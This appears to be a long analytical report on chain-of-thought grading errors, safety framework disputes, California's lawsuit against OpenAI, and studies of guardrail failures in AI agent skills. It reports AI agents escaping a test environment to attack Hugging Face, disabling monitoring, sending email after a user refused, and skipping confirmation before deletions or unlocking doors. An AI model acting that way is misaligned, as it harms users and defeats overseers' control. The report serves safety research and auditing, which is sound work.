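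- Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
- OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can read a model stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
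- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose and looked for changes in it. All but one of these used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the amounts of training tested were not enough to change the properties OpenAI examined.

### What OpenAI's evidence can't rule out

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or rare for the tests to detect.

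Take the comparison of graders. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of episodes anyway, Redwood suggests, so a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unseen. One per cent of 1.5% is a tiny share of training, but the training was enormous. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the reasoning could have swayed the reward on up to

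$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

tokens, or 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks this could plausibly exceed the training in almost any published experiment on how fast such pressure damages a model's reasoning. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

Redwood also describes a case that the monitorability score would miss. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power, and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. That would be 1.5 episodes in every 100,000 (the review gives ten times that figure, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the score would stay the same. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

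Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things. Even if it did, Redwood thinks a monitor would probably catch the model trying to do damage, because the reasoning behind the harmful act would still show. The suppression would more likely hide early evidence that something is wrong with the model. The 3% and the 80% are both personal judgements, but they seem sensible given how indirect the evidence is.

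Confidence in the conclusion also depends on trust in OpenAI. Redwood found the post very reasonable if the missing details are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood also asked for the average difference between the rewards that graders gave with and without the reasoning, relative to the normal spread of rewards, which would show more directly how much the reasoning mattered.

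### How many random checks would have found it

Redwood argues that Anthropic could have found the large error by having someone read exactly what the reward code received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If a share $p$ of all episodes is faulty, the chance that $n$ independent random checks miss every faulty one is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

For Mythos Preview, $p$ is 0.08, so the chance of finding no faulty episodes in 100 checks is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. On average, the reader would find eight. The same 100 checks are much less useful for detecting errors that affect a smaller share of episodes.

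| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, the smaller error | 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

The last row is slightly optimistic, since Anthropic gave 0.01% as an upper limit and the true rate may be lower. Reading 30,000 episodes by hand to find one such episode is impractical.

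The arithmetic also holds only if the sample covers all of training. Someone who drew all 100 episodes from programming tasks would probably have missed the large error, because it was in computer use, office work and science problems. And whoever reads the episodes has to know that reasoning in the grader's input is a fault. Redwood suspects that miscommunication on this point may have been part of the problem at Anthropic.

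A better sample would take a few episodes from every environment. These faults come from the way an environment passes text to its reward code, so one episode may be enough to show the fault. The smaller Opus 4.6 error involved a single kind of request, and such a sample might have caught it with far fewer than 30,000 checks. Redwood suggests concentrating some checks on the end of training, where a few episodes can have an outsized influence on the final model.

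### Changing only the reasoning

Reading the input shows whether the reward code *receives* the reasoning. A stronger test, which Redwood also proposes, shows whether the reasoning changes the reward. Engineers take a finished episode, replace the chain of thought, leave everything else alone and run the reward code again:

$$\Delta = R(x, c', a) - R(x, c, a)$$

$R$ is the reward, $x$ is the task, $a$ is the model's actions and answers, $c$ is the original reasoning and $c'$ is the replacement. In an office task, the original might read "the totals match the invoices" and the replacement "I couldn't find the invoices, so I made the totals up", while the finished spreadsheet stays the same. If the code follows the rule, $\Delta$ is zero. A computer can run this check on thousands of episodes without anyone reading them.

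AI graders complicate the test because they may give the same episode a 7 one time and a 6 the next. Engineers have to score some unaltered episodes twice to learn how much the reward varies by itself, and then look for differences larger than that. If the differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the reasoning shifts the reward by $\delta$ on average, they need roughly $4(\sigma/\delta)^2$ pairs for the average shift to be two standard errors from zero. A shift of $\sigma/10$ takes about 400 pairs, and a shift of $\sigma/100$ takes about 40,000. The test is good at finding a grader that clearly reacts to the reasoning, but like OpenAI's comparison, it can miss very small effects. For those cases it is simpler to search the grader's input for the reasoning text and treat any match as a fault, whatever its effect.

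The replacements should include the kinds of admission that a monitor is meant to catch. If engineers swap one bland paragraph for another, even a grader that penalizes every confession may give both the same score, and the test would pass without detecting the penalty.

Passing the test would show that the reward code follows the rule, but not that the model's reasoning is trustworthy. Medical device makers likewise have to check both that a safety measure is in place and that it works. Redwood thinks two other influences may matter more than the accidental grading. Models learn from the reasoning of older models, including its faults, and a model rewarded for clean answers may start to write clean reasoning as well. For this reason, Redwood warns companies and activists against focusing too much on the grading errors.

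Still, the test takes little work. Redwood estimates that noticing the error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training begins would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses by people outside the company, and the real figure could easily be several times higher, because teams keep adding environments and somebody has to maintain the check. Even so, the check would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

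On May 8, OpenAI (2026) said it was improving its safeguards against accidental grading and its real-time detection of it. Its first scan had found the fault in models that people were already using, but a check during training could stop the run while engineers can still repair it.

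## OpenAI's system cards, its safety framework and California's law

Anthropic and OpenAI could search their training runs for violations because the rule against grading a model's reasoning was clear. Many promises in a system card are harder to check, because the card describes what the company did but doesn't list what the system had to do. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to reconstruct such a list for GPT-5 in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a card of about 60 pages.

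### The requirements behind the GPT-5 card

Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, marked every claim in the card. A claim was any statement about what the model can or can't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. A third expert, who works on requirements and safety-critical systems, reviewed the findings with them in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They ended up with 74 claims.

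The three annotators then inferred the requirement each claim seemed to serve and together merged the results into 22 requirements. They also had to settle what some terms meant. For example, the card defines "deception", but the team took its definition of sycophantic behaviour from Wikipedia.

The claims are very unevenly spread, as a few of the requirements show:

| Implied requirement for GPT-5 | Claims that support it |
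|---|---|
| Little or no chemical or biological capability | 29 |
| Less sycophancy than earlier models | 5 |
| Fewer hallucinations than earlier models | 4 |
| Ongoing research into users' emotional dependency | 3 |
| Fairness | 1 |

So 39% of the claims support a single requirement. That may be a sensible priority, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than a biased answer. A count of claims is also a poor measure of how good the evidence is, but the evidence for fairness is thin. OpenAI names one benchmark and gives the results, without defining fairness or saying which groups it covers.

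The requirement on emotional dependency has a different problem. It states only an intention to do research, so nothing GPT-5 does could violate it, and nobody could write a test that the model might fail.

Khuu and colleagues also found that many claims support several requirements, and that changing one claim can affect up to ten of the 22. If OpenAI replaced a filter, somebody might have to recheck nearly half the requirements, and the card has no links to show which ones.

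The study covers one card, although the team's preliminary work on three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, suggested similar results. It does not report how often the annotators disagreed, and the team did not interview the people who wrote the card. The study traces the card's claims to requirements but does not check whether GPT-5 behaved as the card said. The provider audits described earlier suggest that outsiders would struggle to check this.

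### Requirements kept in a second document

Some of the 22 requirements come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. A system card reports how a model measured against those levels, so a reader needs both documents to know what OpenAI has promised. Khuu and colleagues argue that needing both makes it harder for auditors to establish a system's actual safety limits.

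The team's own list of requirements may illustrate the difficulty, since three specialists spent weeks on the card and still seem to have got two items wrong. One requires GPT-5 to show "little to no" chemical or biological capability, but OpenAI treats the GPT-5 models as High in that area and relies on safeguards to contain the risk. Half of the evidence the team found for this requirement is about safeguards. The other requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI's framework tracks self-improvement as a danger.

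### The first model rated High for cybersecurity

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called it the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule out that it could, because it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. In one, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

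A High rating triggers several safeguards. As summarized in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), they include tighter security, protection against misuse by customers, and protection against *misalignment* when OpenAI uses the model heavily for its own research. A misaligned model works against what its developers intended, perhaps by deceiving them or hiding what it can do.

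The card describes the misuse safeguards at length, including a two-stage monitor that can block dangerous answers, identity checks for people who often use the riskier features, and more than 3,500 hours of attempts by hired testers to defeat the monitor. The card contains much less on misalignment. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, but asynchronously, so this monitoring could not stop an action as it happened. The company conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

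In a note at the end of that passage, OpenAI explained why it had gone ahead anyway. It had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for every model with a High cybersecurity rating before OpenAI used it internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

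The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Write $H$ for a High cybersecurity rating, $L$ for long-range autonomy and $S$ for the duty to have misalignment safeguards. The two readings are then

$$\text{Midas Project: } H \Rightarrow S \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } (H \land L) \Rightarrow S$$

They disagree only about a model that has $H$ without $L$, and OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model.

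### The arguments for each reading

OpenAI's case is that a model good at hacking can do little damage inside the company unless it is also inclined to cause harm and able to keep working towards that goal without help. If the model lacks that autonomy, the extra safeguards take time and prevent little. OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that the model had completed the full testing and governance process. It said proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

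The Midas Project bases its case on the wording of the two documents. The framework attached the safeguards to the High rating, and OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Agreement among advocates of stricter AI safety is weaker evidence than a neutral lawyer's opinion would be, but OpenAI itself accepted that its wording could give this impression.

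The Midas Project also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. OpenAI had reason to review the requirements for the High cybersecurity threshold in November 2025, when it said in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards were required. The company wrote that it had no robust evaluation or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench coding tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

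Some of the evidence in OpenAI's card also points towards autonomy. In the section on simulated networks, OpenAI writes that the results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage skills, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the tasks were short and told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo found low rates of deception when the model had not been asked to deceive. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, because OpenAI had not said how much autonomy would count.

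OpenAI's rule is a defensible policy, but the Midas Project's reading seems closer to the framework's public wording. If the Midas Project is right, the misalignment safeguards were required but not implemented. If OpenAI is right, the requirement was close to meaningless, because nobody had a reliable test for the condition that would trigger it.

### When a clarification changes the rule

A control goes stale when the system changes but the text stays the same. In this case, OpenAI kept the framework's text but announced a narrower meaning for it in a note deep inside one product's system card, so someone who read only the framework could not have known about the change.

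Such a note may honestly record what the authors always meant, or it may relax a rule that has become inconvenient. Outsiders can't easily tell which. The most useful evidence would be a dated internal document, from before the model's test results came in, in which OpenAI applied the narrower reading. Publishing one would have strengthened its case considerably. (Avionics standards try to avoid the problem by asking for precise, testable requirements before anyone writes the code.)

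Other companies have also explained after the fact why a rule did not apply. Gallagher writes that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not cover a model designed for coding.

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update. The Midas Project suspects that Deep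 Think was already running on the new model, but this is an inference from the timing.

In all these cases, the companies had a clear incentive to conclude that their models lacked risky capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. OpenAI would have had to hold back a flagship product if it had found that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and the people who had to decide had no fixed threshold to apply.

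### What SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, such a dispute has also been a legal question in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first US law on developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

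California's SB 53 leaves most of a safety framework's content to the developer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described this as a low floor because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Two parts of the law could apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. If the framework required the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI failed to follow it. The statement that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards" could also have misled readers, although the note qualifying it was in the same card, which would help OpenAI argue that it acted in good faith. The 30-day rule seems to matter less, because OpenAI published its interpretation and its reasons on the day of the release. But the rule gives companies a reason to describe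 a change as a clarification, since a clarification arguably isn't a modification.

A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher says that it defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet the safety thresholds. Gallagher proposes that an expert body under government supervision write the standards, as happens in accounting. She also reports Dean Ball's view that it is a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

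### From the Codex complaint to California's lawsuit

OpenAI said in February that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office, which enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The question arose again in July, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. They had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The duty now seemed to apply under OpenAI's own reading of its framework.

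Several experts thought that the models might even have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI says in the framework that it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The definition of this level is also ambiguous. It refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston was unsure whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said that it was reviewing the incident.

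On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a separate, upcoming model called Astra might be Critical. The company was already revising the framework by then, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

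OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The Hugging Face attack had not triggered any of the law's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

That may help explain why the lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16 doesn't seem to rest on SB 53. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could still try to use it to argue a breach of SB 53. But the complaint opens with the attack, OpenAI's weak containment of its test models, and the company's assurances to the public.

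The state does make an accusation close to the Midas Project's, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, which is far below SB 53's maximum.

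In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The suit's allegations remain unproven.

Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Misalignment safeguards are supposed to stop this kind of behaviour, so the report makes their absence in February look less like a technicality, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous then. Two days after the suit, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment. No court or regulator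 appears to have decided what the framework required in February, and this suit may not settle the question because it centres on the July attack.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with documents that go out of date. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it current. This has applied to new models since August 2025. The same part of the Act requires frontier developers to adopt a policy like the Preparedness Framework, as Nolan notes. They can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that had signed the code as meeting the state's requirements too.

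Khuu and colleagues cite a different provision, Article 11, as an example of a rule that system cards help companies meet. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires documentation before a system goes on the market and updates afterwards. That duty is not yet in force. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

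The EU and California also differ in who can read a developer's documents. SB 53 requires the developer to publish its framework, while the technical documentation under Article 53 goes to the EU's AI Office on request and can stay confidential. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, European officials could ask for the tests behind OpenAI's judgement about autonomy, but customers would still have only the system card.

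## Guardrails that never take effect, from chip verification to AI agent skills

OpenAI said its framework required misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, which it had no reliable way to measure. A rule can't be broken if the condition that triggers it is never met. Chip designers encountered such rules in the 1990s and found a way to detect them automatically.

### A rule that passes because nothing happens

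Faults in a chip are expensive to fix after manufacture, so designers check the design first. One method is *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model of the design can reach and reports whether a given rule always holds. Take the rule that every request is eventually acknowledged:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{AG}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\ \text{acknowledged})$$

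$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point in every possible run", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "sooner or later, whatever happens". Suppose the designer forgot to connect the request line, so no request ever occurs. The rule then holds at every point, so the checker reports a pass even if the circuit that sends acknowledgements is missing.

To expose the problem, the designer replaces "acknowledged" with "false", which can never happen:

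$$\varphi' = \mathbf{AG}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\ \text{false})$$

The rule $\varphi'$ requires something impossible after every request, so a design can satisfy it only by never producing a request. If the design fails $\varphi'$, requests do occur and the original rule was tested, but if it passes $\varphi'$ too, its pass on the original rule was *vacuous*.

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, published an efficient test of this kind in 1997 for a restricted class of rules. They reported that typically 20% of rules passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the chip's surroundings. The 20% figure seems to be a rule of thumb from one company's projects and may not hold for other companies or today's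 chips.

Kupferman and Vardi later extended the test to richer rules and to every part of a rule. If $K$ is the model of the design and $\psi$ is some part of the rule $\varphi$, the rule passes vacuously when

$$K \models \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad K \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot]$$

In words, the design satisfies the rule both before and after the designer replaces $\psi$ with the value that makes the rule hardest to satisfy. That value is "false" for "acknowledged" and "true" for "request". Replacing "request" with "true" gives a new rule that acknowledgements must keep coming whether or not there are any requests. A design whose acknowledgement line is stuck on would satisfy this rule. Likewise, a chatbot filter that blocks every message would pass a test containing only dangerous messages.

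The more thorough test can find faults that the 1997 version misses. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi applied it to a multiplier circuit. One rule required the output to be valid if an operation started with two valid inputs. The older test had reported no problems, but 20 of the 24 possible replacements in this rule passed vacuously. The researchers traced this to several causes. The model of the circuit's surroundings never set the "start" input, and an overflow could corrupt part of the result. The output also always counted as valid, whatever the inputs, so the rule was weaker than it needed to be.

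Some of the extra reports are noise. In another of their examples, the test showed only that the designer could have written the rule more briefly. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, noted that engineers do not consider every vacuous pass a problem. They recommended focusing on rules whose condition never arises, which in their experience always indicated a real fault. Most industrial model-checking tools include some form of vacuity detection, according to *Timed Vacuity*, a paper on real-time systems.

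Nobody can explore every state of a language model, but developers can apply the same substitution to a set of tests. They replace a rule with one that no system could satisfy and run the tests again. If the results don't change, no test depends on the rule. If OpenAI had done this with its rule against flattery in April 2025, the results of its release evaluations would not have changed.

### From a guardrail to a forbidden path

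The study of AI agent skills that supplied the Coda examples found similar problems in rules written in plain English. On March 7, 2026, Li and colleagues collected all 13,433 skills on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. They kept the 402 that declared explicit safety rules, could change or send something, handled sensitive resources and had working code. In 120 of these (30%), ordinary requests led the agent to break at least one of the skill's guardrails.

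The researchers' tool records each run as a graph of events, so that they don't have to rely on a language model to judge whether the run broke a rule. An event might be a call to a program, access to a file or a question to the user. Links show which event started another, passed data to it or came before it. Labels mark events that, for example, handle the user's input, ask for confirmation or change something.

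A guardrail then becomes a path that must not appear in the graph. For "deletions require user confirmation", the path is

$$\phi = (\text{source: user's request},\ \ \text{sink: deletion},\ \ \text{gate: confirmation})$$

A run breaks the guardrail if a chain of linked events leads from the source to the sink without passing through the gate. A language model uses the original sentence only to fill in a form with four fields: the action, whether that action starts or ends the path, the gate, and any further detail. Ordinary code builds the path from the form, so a person can inspect the tool's interpretation of each rule. A language model also labels the events, and a wrong label can still produce a wrong verdict.

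In the Coda deletion, the agent responded to the user's request by running a command that deleted the document without confirmation. It used an option meant for unattended scripts and had decided that the words "in interactive mode" excluded it. This is the same problem the chip designers had. Because the agent treated the rule's condition as unmet, the same run would have satisfied even the rule "in interactive mode, never delete anything".

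The skill's developer had planned for a person at a keyboard, who can answer a prompt, and for a script that somebody has authorised in advance, but not for an agent. An agent can't answer a prompt in a terminal, but it can usually ask its user in the chat. The developer could fix the rule by requiring agents to ask their users and wait for a clear yes.

The rule was badly designed whether or not the agent broke it, because most users would expect the agent to ask before deleting their document. The agent arguably kept to the letter of the rule, since the skill let scripts skip confirmation. The forbidden path is stricter than the rule's text because it leaves out the words "in interactive mode".

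The publishing example has a different defect, which is that the command with the confirmation flag was missing. (Elsewhere the paper says the program ignored the flag, which would also leave the control unimplemented.) The agent could still publish because the developer had attached the only check to one route, while the agent's credentials worked on others. It would have been safer to put the check in the service itself, or to give the agent credentials that can't publish until a person approves.

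### Generating ordinary requests

Nobody can list everything users might ask for, so the tool generates requests and adjusts them according to the results. It starts with plain tasks for each of the skill's functions, tasks that come close to a guardrail, and broad requests such as "Clean up my workspace". A language model then rewrites one message at a time in one of 16 ways. The new version might make the user's agreement vaguer, mention that a manager has already approved, or ask the agent to "take care of" a file. A separate model rejects anything that resembles an attack, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

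The agent runs in a sealed environment where its actions have no real effect, and each run gets a score for how close it came to a violation:

$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{3}(m_s + m_d + m_v)$$

Here $m_s$ is 1 if the source appeared, $m_d$ is 1 if the sink appeared as well, and $m_v$ is 1 if a path joined them without a gate. An agent that only lists the user's documents scores 1/3. One that asks for confirmation and then deletes a document scores 2/3, which means the request reached the guardrail and a variation of it may get past the guardrail. The tool favours the kinds of rewriting that have scored well so far and gives extra credit for runs that show new patterns of behaviour.

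The search took 11 minutes per skill on average. The full tool found violations in 17 of 50 sampled skills, but only in 8 when the researchers replaced the language model's rewriting with fixed paraphrases. The scores could also help detect vacuous passes. If no request for a given guardrail scored above 1/3, the lack of violations would not be evidence that the guardrail works.

### What the 30% measures

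The researchers chose the 402 skills, about 3% of the marketplace, because they combine explicit rules with risky actions. The agent tried each request three times and the tool merged the records, so a single lapse could count as a violation. Some requests also make it hard to tell a violation from a reasonable guess. A user who answers "Whatever, just go ahead" has arguably agreed, even if the skill accepts only "yes". The tests used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may do better.

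The researchers reported previously unknown, security-relevant violations in 26 skills to the people responsible. The maintainers or OpenClaw had confirmed three by the time the researchers submitted the paper. Together, these points suggest that probably well below 30% of skills would do something their users clearly didn't want.

Some cases are serious, though. One smart-home skill required confirmation before the agent locked or unlocked any door, but when a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, it did so immediately. The confirmation code treated a missing answer as a yes, and a more general command could reach the lock without any check. OpenClaw classed the report of this problem as urgent and temporarily hid the skill from public view. In another case, an agent drafted an email and asked for approval. The user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the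 user had already agreed by supplying the subject and text. Each of these skills had more than 1,000 downloads.

Li and colleagues sorted the underlying faults into six kinds:

| Defect | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| The rule assumes a person at a keyboard | An agent can't answer the confirmation prompt, so it uses an option that skips it |
| The rule covers only some risky actions | A remote-login skill requires confirmation to add a computer but not to remove one |
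| Important words have no definition | An agent treats the details of an email as approval to send it |
| The rule relies on something missing | A security-audit skill calls for a script that isn't in the package, so the agent writes and runs its own |
| The warning comes too late | A finance skill's closing notes call a command destructive, but its quick-start steps include it |
| Rules contradict each other | A payment skill forbids collecting personal data, but its sign-up requires a name and phone number |

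The study gives counts for only three of these (five violations each for the keyboard problem and the missing resources, and ten skills with late warnings), so it is unclear how common the others are. Careful reading would not have caught many of the faults. In 46 of the 120 skills, a language model reviewer had rated every guardrail as well written.

### The same faults in large companies' skills

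*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found similar faults in skills from companies including NVIDIA, Databricks, Microsoft and Anthropic. The faults therefore aren't limited to amateurs' skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, where anyone can publish. The researchers' monitor, also called VIGIL, raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, and they confirmed violations in 34 of those runs.

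Some of the faults were in the text of the skills. An NVIDIA skill for running jobs on shared computers set no limit on retries, so an agent kept submitting expensive jobs after its evaluations had failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In other runs, the rule was clear but the agent ignored it. For example, one agent overwrote an existing instructions file even though a Microsoft skill forbade it.

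A Databricks case falls in between. The company's core skill required agents to stop if the Databricks command-line program was missing or out of date, but the skills that used the program didn't repeat the rule. When the agent's version check did not return an acceptable result, the agent carried on. The rule was in one document and the instructions for the work were in another, much as with OpenAI's framework and its system cards.

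VIGIL compares each action with the record of the run so far before the action takes effect. This lets it enforce rules about order, such as checking a file before using it, which a filter that examines one action at a time can easily miss. In a test on 152 labelled runs, it detected 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. A language model that read the whole record detected 48 of the 72 violations.

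VIGIL can't detect what happens inside a script. In one run, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file before anything could check the archive, and VIGIL detected only that the agent had started a script. VIGIL does guard against vacuous rules by reporting a rule as unsupported when it can't connect the rule to any event it can recognise. A monitor that silently kept such a rule would always report a pass.

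### Rules enforced in code

Many of these failures were possible because the rule was a sentence that a language model had to interpret and remember. An obvious response is to put the rule in code. For example, an airline's agent can't cancel a stranger's ticket if the cancellation function first checks that the ticket belongs to the person asking.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many rules developers could enforce this way. Of the 80 AI agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. Most of those gave the agent no safety rules, and the rest gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe". The researchers therefore used two benchmarks that had precise rules and wrote rules for a third.

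| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| Total | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, such as checking that the customer owns the ticket. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the airline tasks, the rate was 52% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5.

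With the checks in code, every action that would break these rules was rejected, so violations fell to zero. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as before. The in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, while GPT-5's on the airline tasks rose only slightly, from 68% to 70%. Hong and colleagues think the checks can help because a blocked agent gets an error message that explains the rule, and then often finds a permitted way to finish.

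The 74% is a rough figure. The researchers judged for themselves what code could enforce, and language models wrote the medical rules. Without the medical rules, the share is 86%. More importantly, each of the three agents has a narrow job and a small set of tools. An OpenClaw agent can run almost any command, so listing everything it must not do would be far harder.

The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and words that call for judgement. For example, an airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks for it". The researchers suggest that a developer could replace this with a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but the rule would turn away a customer who asked for "something for my trouble".

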